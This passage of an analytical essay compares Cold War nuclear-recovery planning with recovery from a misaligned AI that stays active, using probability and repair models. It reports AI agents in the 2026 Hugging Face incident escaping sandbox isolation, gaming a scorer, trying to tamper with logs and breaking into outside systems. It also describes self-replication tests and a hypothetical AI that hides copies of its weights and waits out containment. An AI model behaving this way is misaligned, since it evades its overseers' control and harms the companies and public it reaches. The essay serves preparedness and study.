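In the same year as the historical survey, Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, asked how much the survivors could physically produce. Sidney Winter, also at RAND, called an economy viable if it could do three things without outside help: feed its workers well enough to keep them productive and willing to work, meet fixed claims such as defence, and replace worn-out equipment. Hill (1987), who reviewed three decades of this research for FEMA in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, gives Winter's condition for breaking even:

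L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

L is the number of workers and K is the amount of capital, meaning buildings and machines. Output per worker, f, rises with capital per worker. On the other side of the equation, c is consumption per worker, d is the share of capital that wears out in a year, and R is the fixed claims. If the attack leaves less capital than the equation requires, people can still live off stocks while they rebuild. Winter described this as a race between restoring capital and using up the stocks.

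Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs 40 units of goods a year for its workers and fixed claims. Every 10 units of capital produce 5 units of goods a year, and 1 of the 10 wears out. The country breaks even at 100 units of capital, which produce 50 units of goods, enough to meet those needs and replace the 10 units of capital that wear out. An attack leaves it with 60 units of capital. As long as stocks cover people's needs, everything the country produces can go into rebuilding.

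| Months after the attack | Capital, with stocks for 12 months | Capital, with stocks for 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 90 | 90 |
| 16 | 88 | 102 |
| 36 | 77 | 104 |

Capital reaches 100 units after about 15 months. The country with 16 months of stocks reaches this level just before they run out, and then grows slowly without them. The country with 12 months of stocks has only 90 units of capital when they run out. These produce 45 units of goods a year, but it needs 49. Its machines wear out faster than it replaces them, and by the third year it can't produce even the 40 units of goods it would need if it replaced none.

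Winter warned that his model was probably too optimistic, because it treated capital as one interchangeable stock. An attack might leave plenty of factories but hardly any oil refineries. Later researchers therefore used input-output models, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Their results depended heavily on how rigid they made those links. In 1965 J. Wright and B. Smith modelled an attack that left 82% of American industrial capacity standing. In their model, none of the surviving capacity could operate if every industry still needed all its usual inputs, but 78% of it could if industries did without less essential ones.

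Most of these studies were fairly hopeful. One from 1973 concluded that output could return to its pre-attack level within ten years, even after the heavier attacks it considered. But Hill points out that such models assumed the survival of money, property law, markets and managers, the things Hirshleifer most feared would be lost. Later models included some of them. In 1980, researchers led by Peterson found a threshold of damage beyond which the psychological effects on survivors would prevent recovery, though they had to assume how badly survivors would react.

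### The 1979 assessment

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) covers four sizes of attack on each superpower. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, wrote it at the request of the Senate's foreign relations committee.

| Attack | Deaths in the first weeks | Prospects for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One large or ten small weapons on Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million | The city's centre would be hard to rebuild |
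| Ten missiles or bombers on oil refineries | About 5 million Americans or 1 million Soviets | Possible, after years of great hardship |
| Missile silos, bomber and submarine bases | Under 1% to 11% of Americans, under 1% to 5% of Soviets | The economy would remain viable |
| Military and economic targets, with much of the arsenal | 35–77% of Americans, 20–40% of Soviets | Impossible to predict |

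The estimates vary widely, mainly because of different assumptions about where people would be and how many would take shelter. Even in the best case, the least destructive attack on military bases would kill more than a million people. OTA expected that replacing the dead after an attack on American bases would take decades.

For the largest attack, OTA described the same race as Winter but put more weight on organisation. It thought survivors would probably have enough equipment and would not at first be desperately short of any essential except medicine. OTA expected the most serious problems to be security, payment and ownership. People would hesitate to go to work if looters might empty their homes. The government would want a national survey of surviving goods, but owners would expect it to confiscate whatever they declared. If the United States lost the race, falling consumption would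 probably reduce production further, and the country could end up with the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages.

OTA concluded that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those analysts tried to estimate. Some would certainly happen, but on an unknown scale. Fire is the clearest example, because it depends on the weather and how houses are built. Military planners therefore counted only blast, so their figures were probably too low. Other effects, such as epidemics, lasting ecological damage and the break-up of the country into regions, might not happen at all. OTA also commissioned a short story about survivors in Charlottesville, Virginia, because a list of uncertainties gave readers little idea of what life would be like after an attack.

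The possibility that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the earth became much more prominent after 1983, when atmospheric scientists argued that this "nuclear winter" could last for months or longer. A 2022 study estimated that famine after an American-Russian war could kill more than five billion people, though researchers dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. In Winter's terms, a failed harvest cuts production and uses up stocks at the same time, including in countries that were not attacked.

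### Keeping a government in being

Ownership, money and rationing all depend on a recognised authority. Plans to preserve that authority are called continuity of government, and Garrett Graff describes the American version in *Raven Rock* (2017), named after a military command post inside a mountain in Pennsylvania. Civilian officials had Mount Weather in Virginia, and Congress had a bunker under a hotel in West Virginia that stayed secret until a newspaper revealed it in 1992.

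The plans had several parts:

- Succession. The law lists who becomes president if those ahead of them die, and departments wrote similar lists for their own offices. One cabinet member stays away when the rest gather for the president's annual address to Congress.
- Relocation. Officials practised leaving Washington. In a 1955 exercise, about 15,000 federal employees moved to sites outside the capital.
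- Duplicate records. Agencies stored copies of the documents they would need to operate, and some companies kept theirs in old mines.
- Delegated authority. President Eisenhower authorised some military commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. He also chose private citizens in advance to run emergency agencies, including the president of the CBS television network for communications.
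- Economic controls. Federal plans provided for rationing and for freezing prices, wages and rents. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept billions of dollars in cash in a Virginia bunker to restart payments.

Planners disagreed about economic controls. Rationing gives food to people who have lost their incomes, but Hirshleifer regarded price ceilings as the first step towards collapse. After studying West Germany's recovery, Hill also recommended less central control than some other researchers had proposed. OTA noted that central planners would lack the data they needed, but that without central planning it was unclear who would feed refugees or what people would use as money.

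The Soviet Union already had central controls, and the US Office of Technology Assessment thought that its government would probably keep its authority after an attack through rationing, internal passports and command of transport. The CIA estimated in 1978 that Soviet bunkers could protect about 110,000 leaders. But Edward Geist, who compares Soviet and US civil defence in *Armageddon Insurance* (2019), concludes that both countries mostly failed to prepare their societies for nuclear war. He attributes their choices largely to rivalry between institutions rather than strategic calculation.

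Continuity plans protected officials better than the public. They left open whether survivors would obey a government that had sheltered in a bunker but failed to protect them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought discontent might shift power towards local authorities. Greene and colleagues reviewed the evidence that political order would collapse and found it unconvincing, but they said the lack of realistic plans for managing what survived could be an "Achilles heel".

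### If the war continued

All the analyses in the 1979 assessment assumed that the war ended after the attack. OTA acknowledged this and asked what would happen if "a few additional weapons" hit the new centres of population and government just as people were restoring an economy.

In the earlier example, a second attack that destroyed a fifth of the country's capital during the first 15 months would delay its return to the break-even level by nearly seven months, so 16 months of stocks would no longer be enough. If the attack came just after the stocks ran out, when the country had 102 units of capital, it would leave about 82 and start the decline that the less prepared country suffered. If a long war instead destroyed 10% of capital a year, the break-even level would rise from 100 to 133, because people would have to replace bombed machines as well as worn-out ones. The country would then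 need stocks for about 32 months. If the losses reached 40% a year, no amount of stocks would be enough.

An enemy could also choose what to destroy. One study for the civil defence agency estimated that only seven more weapons would cut American oil refining below what recovery required. Models used to identify the industries most worth protecting could also be used to identify the best targets. In 1974 the United States made preventing a quick Soviet recovery an aim of its own nuclear targeting. A government under attack would have to choose between producing as much as possible, which would leave workers exposed to more attacks, and protecting workers, which would reduce production. OTA described this dilemma for the Soviet Union. Further war might also divert surviving industry to making weapons.

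British planners considered a longer war earlier than most. In its 1954 defence white paper, the government expected a short period of intense atomic attacks. If these did not settle the war, both sides would fight on with what remained while trying to recover their strength, which the paper called "broken-backed" warfare. The idea suited the Royal Navy because Britain depended on imports and would still need ships to protect its convoys.

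The hydrogen bomb made broken-back war seem implausible. In 1955 a secret British study led by William Strath estimated that ten such bombs could kill 12 million people and seriously injure another 4 million, together about a third of the population. It was difficult to see how a country in that state could rebuild, let alone keep fighting. British defence policy soon relied mainly on deterring an attack. Civil defence planners still prepared for survivors to be cut off from one another, and planned for regional commissioners to govern their areas with almost unlimited powers.

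Officials in Washington again took up the idea of a long nuclear war around 1980. That July President Jimmy Carter signed PD-59, a directive calling for forces and command systems that could survive and fight for a long time, with some weapons held in reserve. A companion directive dealt with continuity of government. According to the journalist James Mann, the Reagan administration then rehearsed sending several teams to different places, each with a cabinet member who could act as president if the others were dead. The teams would have needed to move between sites only if the enemy might still be firing.

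Civilian recovery planning did not adapt to the armed forces' plans for a nuclear war lasting months. Economists mostly modelled recovery after the war had ended. In 1987 Hill listed economic controls for a prolonged nuclear conflict, in which the economy might gradually break into fragments, as a subject that still needed research. Planning recovery during such a war may have been impossible. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said publicly that he doubted a nuclear exchange could stay limited, and an unlimited one might have left little to rebuild.

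### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that many plans for extreme disasters are "fantasy documents". Organisations write these plans when the public expects them to control a danger they don't know how to control. The plans reassure people, and the organisations themselves, without giving anyone usable instructions. Many planners believe what they write, so Clarke does not accuse them of lying.

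Planners can make an unknown event seem manageable by treating it as similar to one they understand. One example is crisis relocation, an American plan to move well over 100 million people from likely target areas to rural towns when war seemed near. Its supporters cited successful hurricane evacuations. But hurricane evacuees are not targets, and the surrounding region can take them in. Much recovery research relied on similar comparisons, including Hirshleifer's between nuclear attack and the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

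Defenders reply that parts of a plan can be useful even if the whole fails. In 1957 Eisenhower told an audience of executives whom the government had recruited for emergency jobs that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". Stocks give survivors more time in Winter's race to restore production before supplies run out. Copies of land records would help survivors prove who owned a house, which was one of OTA's worries, and succession rules settle who is in charge without negotiation. Crisis relocation is different because it works only if every step in a series succeeds. If there are ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 11%.

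Limited evidence supports the defenders. On 11 September 2001, officials responded to the terrorist attacks using bunkers and procedures that earlier governments had prepared for nuclear war, and helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather. But President George W. Bush, aboard Air Force One, had trouble communicating with Washington, and the attacks were far smaller than any in the 1979 assessment. Stocks also need upkeep. Many of the biscuits that the government put in fallout shelters in the early 1960s had gone rancid by the late 1970s.

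Clarke's criticism still applies strongly to any claim that a plan makes nuclear war survivable, because leaders who believe that claim may take greater risks. An old plan can also discourage people from writing a better one. Greene and colleagues recommended that the government start by withdrawing its 1964 national plan, which was still officially in force fifteen years later.

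## A misaligned AI that remains active: what kind of hazard it would be

Cold War planners had never seen a full nuclear attack, but they knew how warheads behaved and who might launch them. Anyone planning for a misaligned AI that stays active knows much less. The evidence consists of one serious incident, some laboratory tests, an old computer worm that proved hard to remove, and a few role-playing exercises.

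### Four situations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by Yoshua Bengio, limits its definition of loss of control to scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats such scenarios as hypothetical. For one to occur, an AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the access to cause harm.

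Other researchers define loss of control differently. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, distinguishes three degrees of it. It found that some existing definitions require only that people lose reliable oversight, while others require that they have no clear way to regain control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plan on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible".

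"Extremely costly" covers very different conditions for people trying to rebuild. The table separates four situations by what people know and what the AI can still do. The division is informal, and no agency uses it.

| Situation | What people know | What the AI can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, and verified | Searchers have good evidence that no usable copy remains | Nothing |
| Quiet, absence unproven | Nobody has seen any activity, but the search was incomplete | Perhaps nothing, perhaps return |
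| Active but cut off | It is running somewhere, without access to most infrastructure | Affect a few systems, or influence people it can reach |
| Active, with access to infrastructure | It is disrupting or controlling power, water, payments or factories | Damage what crews repair, or keep them out |

The first two situations look the same from outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a copy survives a shutdown, and that a surviving copy has a 10% chance of being detected each month. After a year without any sign of a copy, the chance that one survives has fallen to 22%, and after two years to 7%. The absence of new smallpox cases was similarly informative, because the virus had to keep infecting people to survive. If an AI can stay inactive, so that the monthly chance of detection is only 1%, the chance that a copy survives is still 47% after one year and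 44% after two.

Existing warning scales do not help determine whether a misaligned AI is still present after a crisis. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a scale that runs from 0, where nobody has observed signs of loss of control, to 5, where corrections fail, harm is widespread and few containment options remain. They designed it to detect trouble as it builds up. After a crisis, a hidden AI that had stopped acting would score 0, the same as one that no longer existed.

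### What it would depend on

A trained AI model is mainly a large file of numbers, called weights. The file can sit on a disk without power for years, doing nothing. To act, the model needs four things, and people could try to cut off each of them.

- Chips. The most capable models run on specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. Those two governments could reach most of the hardware if they cooperated, but a single running copy needs only a tiny share of it.
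- Power. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are easy to find and to switch off. Hospitals, banks and power companies may rely on the same buildings, however.
- Networks. An AI without a connection can affect only the equipment it runs on. Revoking its access to accounts and systems can therefore limit the harm before anyone has found every copy.
- People. Somebody has to replace failed chips, pay the electricity bill and keep the building open. An AI might pay or deceive people into doing this, and others might help willingly. Bengio's group mentions people who think humans should have less control over AI, and users who have become attached to a chatbot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

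Cutting off these four things stops an AI from acting, but it does not delete stored copies. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could start the AI again. The smallpox virus also survives in storage, but its official stocks are in two known laboratories.

### Copies, foresight and shared infrastructure

Pathogens multiply too, but a disease dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person, so health workers do not have to find every case. Software has no such threshold, because a single remaining copy can produce any number of others. If searchers have a 95% chance of finding each copy, they have a 60% chance of finding every copy when there are ten, and less than a 1% chance when there are a hundred.

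The second difference is foresight. Bacteria become resistant only after a drug has begun to kill the susceptible ones. An AI that can plan might prepare for a countermeasure before anyone used it, or behave well while people were watching. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models can already sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The report defines such abilities by observable behaviour, so this does not imply that models are conscious. Armies also plan ahead, but their opponents can usually tell what the commanders want, such as territory, and can threaten or offer it. People might not know what a misaligned AI was pursuing, or whether it would keep an agreement.

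The third difference is that an AI would probably run on the electricity, data centres and networks that crews were trying to restore. Successful repairs could then strengthen the hazard. The earlier formula for repair under continuing damage used a constant damage rate. Suppose instead that the rate rises in proportion to Q, the share of function that is working, so that h = kQ. Then

dQ/dt = r(1 − Q) − kQ²

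With an illustrative repair rate of r = 0.25 and k = 0.75, a country at 20% of normal function regains 17 percentage points a month. At 40%, it regains only 3 points a month, and function levels off at about 43%. Officials judging by the early pace might expect full recovery in five months.

That is better than the 25% that the original formula gives for a constant damage rate of 0.75, because this hazard weakens as the system it uses breaks down. An AI with its own chips and power supply would not weaken in this way. The danger is that people may mistake early progress for a sign that the AI has gone.

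### The Hugging Face incident

The closest real event happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

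METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it, and one of the three summarised the findings under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They spent the following days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

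The agents seem to have been focused on the test, with no sign that they aimed to survive beyond it. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the scorer operated. On either account, the agents would have had little use for the stolen access after the test.

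Detection was slow. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The agents had also reached other companies' systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

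Outsiders cannot as easily establish whether anything stayed active. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike were helping to check what the models had done in its own network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so their investigation did not cover what the agents might have left behind. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI and its advisers for evidence that the incident belongs in the first row of the table and not the second.

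Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, so the incident was not a loss of control as Bengio's group defines it. A UN scientific panel published a brief on the incident in September. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones.

### Conficker, the worm nobody finished removing

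Software does not need intelligence to survive efforts to remove it. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), began infecting Windows machines in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a fix, but in January a third of computers still lacked it. Each day the infected machines checked a changing list of internet addresses for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses first, which cut the worm's criminal operators off from most of their network. Two mistakes in March 2009 let the operators update part of the network.

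The criminals eventually abandoned Conficker, but the infections remained. In a review published around the start of 2011, the coalition estimated that more than five million computers were infected. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied records of machines still trying to make contact and found nearly a million infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year after its peak. At that rate, five million at the start of 2011 would become about 0.9 million by September 2014, which agrees with their count. Reducing a million infections to a thousand would take another 15 years at the same rate.

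These counts are approximate because the records showed internet addresses, not machines. In Germany a customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, so a weekly count could include the same computer seven times. The researchers therefore compared hourly counts.

Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up national programmes to help owners clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. Two North American internet providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others soon caught the worm again. Some providers may also have decided that removing a neutralised worm was not worth the expense, much as governments cut malaria programmes when cases become rare. But the infected machines were still vulnerable. About 15% of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous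 criminal network, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the addresses day by day.

Conficker was close to the third situation, since it was still running but cut off from anyone who could direct it. It is an imperfect guide to a misaligned AI, though. Researchers could count infections because infected machines kept contacting servers for instructions, which an AI that planned its own actions would not need, so its copies could be harder to count. In another way, an AI could be easier to find, because Conficker ran unnoticed on ordinary home computers, which are far too small to run today's most capable models.

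### Rehearsing the crisis

Officials have rehearsed the fourth situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Fifty people, about a third of them current or former US officials, played members of the National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

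The players needed to know who had attacked before they could choose a response. They favoured forceful action to forestall a move against Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. All four groups wanted to switch off vulnerable machines, but the players thought the government had little ability to do this and did not know which machines to start with. They asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and one group wanted communications that an AI could not compromise. In two groups, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, since the country might need those machines to recover.

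Another exercise, in Washington, reached the second situation. By one participant's account, the players were working from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and an AI had clearly gone rogue. They unplugged servers around the world, but took a few months to secure everything. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre them. The shutdown had also taken other AI systems offline that might have helped them resist it.

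Neither result is evidence that an AI would behave this way. RAND's designers had decided in advance that the agents were everywhere, so many players unsurprisingly thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The Washington ending depended on the players' opinions about what a very capable AI could do. An exercise can also make an unknown hazard seem familiar if the players treat it as a large cyberattack. Clarke made a similar argument about nuclear plans.

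Exercises are useful for finding gaps in preparation. Smith and colleagues offer their results as a guide to missing knowledge and plans, and the government's inability to switch off particular machines would matter whoever was attacking. The scenario also affects what an exercise can reveal. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals exploited an AI model. That scenario tests cyber defence more than the ability to deal with an AI acting on its own.

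### The case that persistence is unlikely

Some experts think that AI systems will never develop the abilities that loss of control requires, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Bengio's group reports evidence for these views. To persist, an AI would have to combine evading oversight, carrying out long plans, copying itself and withstanding countermeasures in the real world. Models that show such behaviour in laboratories typically fail in basic ways or are detected. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, although they did not prevent it in the research environment where it happened.

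The UK government's AI Security Institute tested separate steps of replication. In its 2025 results, reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but had mixed results on others. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In another laboratory study, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers.

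Having to complete a chain of difficult steps makes the AI less likely to succeed, as it did crisis relocation. At the odds used in that example, a single attempt at replication would succeed about 11% of the time. But an AI may be able to try again, and twenty independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, unless the early failures alerted somebody who could stop the rest. The sceptics' case therefore depends heavily on how quickly people notice, and at OpenAI they took more than two months.

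Some of the sceptics' evidence is also dated. The UK tests used models that companies have since replaced several times. Bengio's group wrote in February 2026 that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In July, OpenAI's agents cooperated for several days. Neither shows that an AI could survive a determined effort to remove it, but long tasks are now less of an obstacle.

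The sceptics are most convincing about the fourth situation, because holding infrastructure for months would probably take a lot of computing power, and people can see large data centres and switch them off. Their case is weaker for a stored copy, which needs only a disk that nobody has checked. The Conficker worm survived for years on computers whose owners could have removed it. A copy of a powerful model would do no harm while dormant, but the danger would return if a person or another AI ran it again.

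## Which recovery models fit an AI that remains active

While searchers look for a copy of the AI on unchecked disks, people still need water, wages and hospitals. People have to decide how much to rebuild before the search ends, and earlier disaster recoveries suggest very different answers. The published plans for a loss of control also take a position on this.

### Plans that run in stages

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) group their recommendations under three headings: detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. None of the headings covers rebuilding. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

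*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, lists four steps: detection, verification, response and recovery. Response consists of containment and then "threat neutralization", which means removing the danger itself. The steps closely follow a guide to computer security incidents from NIST, the US standards agency. Both plans are therefore phase models, although they come from computer security and not from studies of towns hit by disasters. The sequence often works in computer security because a company that has been hacked can usually wipe its machines and restore them from backups.

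*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. People can usually start rebuilding after an earthquake, but they have to keep a country running during an epidemic while it is still spreading, so officials can't tell from the list which example to follow for AI.

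### Contain, neutralise, recover

In Gruetzemacher's plan, containment stops the incident by cutting off what an advanced AI needs to operate at scale. This includes autonomous robots and factories as well as the computing, networks and power described in the previous section. The plan allows the AI to survive containment as long as it can no longer act freely.

He divides containment measures into three classes. The mildest affect at most about one data centre. The second restricts networks and computing across a region or country. The third is an emergency shutdown of power and industry, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He suggests using each class only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would do.

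The earlier repair formula gives a rough version of this rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews restore 25% of lost function a month. Containment switches off 40% of the country's systems, and in the rest it cuts the share of working function that the AI destroys to 5% a month. Function then settles at 50%. Without containment, function would settle at 25% if the AI destroyed 75% of working function a month, and at 50% if it destroyed 25%. At any lower damage rate, containment would leave the country with less function than it would have otherwise. The comparison leaves out the risk that an uncontained AI becomes more dangerous with time.

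Gruetzemacher warns that if people lift containment before neutralising the threat, it may return at nearly its original size, as malaria did in Garki when the spraying trial ended. The AI could also come back better prepared. In his example, it splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves a small program that follows the news. When authorities are reported to be relaxing containment, the program restarts the AI, which now knows why its first attempt failed.

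Even so, he writes that "Containment alone is sufficient for pursuing Recovery", although recovery would be much easier after neutralisation. Officials could leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but keeping networks disconnected. They could also replace the networks and computers, which he thinks would give almost complete confidence that the threat was gone. He doubts that anyone would choose replacement unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. A contained AI would probably stay quiet, so people would be very tempted to switch the old equipment back on.

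The plan therefore assumes that containment will hold, whereas recovery plans usually assume that the danger has passed. Officials at Chernobyl and Montserrat also relied on containment in their zones, but an active AI might try to escape, which soil and lava cannot do.

Some losses of control would involve no such opponent. For example, many AI systems might react to one another too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs sometimes do in a stock market crash. For these cases Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that operators can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Ordinary recovery planning is enough if the danger disappears when the systems are disconnected.

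### How far each model fits

The ratings in this table are judgements. They apply the earlier models to the four situations that a surviving AI could create.

| Model | Removed and verified | Quiet, absence unproven | Active but cut off | Active, with access to infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase models | Best fit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Contaminated land | Not needed | Partial | Partial | Poor |
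| Surveillance after eradication | Partial | Best fit | Poor | Poor |
| Endemic control and resistance management | Not needed | Partial | Best fit | Poor |
| Repair under attack | Not needed | Poor | Partial | Best fit |
| Clear, hold, build | Not needed | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Protracted crisis | Not needed | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Cold War stocks and continuity plans | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

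### After a verified removal

The phase models fit if searchers have good evidence that no usable copy of the AI remains. The damage is then fixed, so assessors can count it, and the problems are the familiar ones of money, permits and uneven recovery. If the searchers are wrong and a copy reappears after rebuilding has started, planners have to redo their assessments, as in Christchurch after the February 2011 earthquake.

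Deleting every copy of the AI also leaves behind the people, data and methods that produced it, so another developer could train a similar system. Somebody therefore has to keep watch, as WHO does over the official stocks of smallpox virus, though those stocks are easier to watch because they are in known places.

Planners who use phase models also get little warning against rebuilding the same exposure. After an earthquake, residents rebuild the city as they remember it. Companies and ministries would likewise tend to restore their old automated systems, including those that let the AI spread. Gruetzemacher proposes judging a recovery partly by whether people can still change course afterwards. By that standard, a recovery that restores services quickly is still poor if it closes off other options or concentrates power in a few hands.

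### Proving that nothing is left

When nobody has seen any activity but the search was incomplete, officials are in the position of the commissions that certified countries free of smallpox. Their evidence is time without a case. Let p be the chance at the start that a copy survives, and d the chance each month that a surviving copy gives itself away. After n quiet months, the chance that one survives is

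p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

In the previous section's invented example, p is 50%. After a quiet year, the chance that the AI is still active is 22% if d is 10%, or 47% if the AI hides and d is only 1%. To bring that chance below 5%, officials would have to wait 28 months in the first case and more than 24 years in the second.

Officials would not know whether a copy of the AI had survived or how well it was hidden. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy survived, and that it is equally likely to be careless, with a 10% chance of being detected each month, or well hidden, with a 1% chance. After a year without detections, there is still a 37% chance that a copy exists, and about three-quarters of that risk comes from the well-hidden kind. After five years, the chance is still about 22%, nearly all of it from well-hidden copies.

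Searching for surviving copies of the AI helps much more than waiting for signs of them. If an inspection has an 80% chance of finding a surviving copy and finds nothing, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to 17%. If waiting has a 1% chance of revealing a copy each month, the same reduction would take more than 13 years without a detection. The inspection has to look for something the AI cannot easily disguise, such as the electricity a running data centre uses, but that would miss a stored copy, which uses none.

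Officials can use the same reasoning to work out when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose the AI's return would cost as much as 100 months of containment. Another month of waiting is then worth its cost if the chance that a copy exists, multiplied by the chance of noticing it that month, is above 1 in 100. With the careless AI, this holds for about 21 months. With the hidden one it never holds, because even at the start the product is 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 200. Lifting containment would still be unsafe, since the expected loss would equal the cost of about 50 months of containment. If replacing the equipment would remove the danger and cost less than that, officials should replace it.

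All of this assumes that d stays the same. In Gruetzemacher's example, the hidden program acts only when it learns that people are relaxing containment, so a quiet period under containment is no evidence that the program is gone. Officials could test for this by reconnecting one isolated region and watching it closely, but an AI that recognised the test might wait.

An AI may also have left traces in other systems. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that modify themselves, argues that removing the original is not enough if it has influenced other agents, stored memories or merged models. Whoever closes an incident should record what they checked, what remains outside their control, and whether the problem can restart through copies. The survey also recommends that outsiders be able to challenge the finding. WHO had similar reasons for sending foreign experts to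 certify countries.

Smallpox surveillance is the best guide to judging whether a copy is left, but a quiet period is weaker evidence for an AI, because a stored copy can stay dormant, which the virus could not do. Contaminated land is a useful comparison for the long wait that follows, because the hazard can remain for decades without obvious effects. Unlike caesium, though, an AI may move when somebody maps its location. On Montserrat, officials keep the most dangerous zone near the volcano closed but let companies dig sand there under supervision. A country could likewise restrict some networks and allow supervised use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that an organisation believes it has switched off could persist as a "shadow population", and notes that no single party could enforce a shutdown everywhere.

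### Living with copies that are cut off

When an AI is known to be running somewhere without access to most infrastructure, the closest comparison is a country that keeps malaria at a tolerable level. People resume most of their normal activities, and somebody pays every year for the measures that control the disease. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes something similar for a society that has already become vulnerable. Measures such as monitoring, testing and emergency plans would continue indefinitely, keeping that society in "perennial suspension" so that the worst never happens.

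Resistance management also carries over in part. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if AI systems can copy themselves and adapt, the copies that evade detection best will multiply at the expense of the others. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 copies hide well, and that each sweep of the networks finds and removes half of those and 90% of the rest. After three sweeps, about two copies are left, and each is more likely than not to be one that hides well. The remaining copies are therefore much harder to find, and if they multiply, the next outbreak will consist mainly of the kind that the sweeps often miss.

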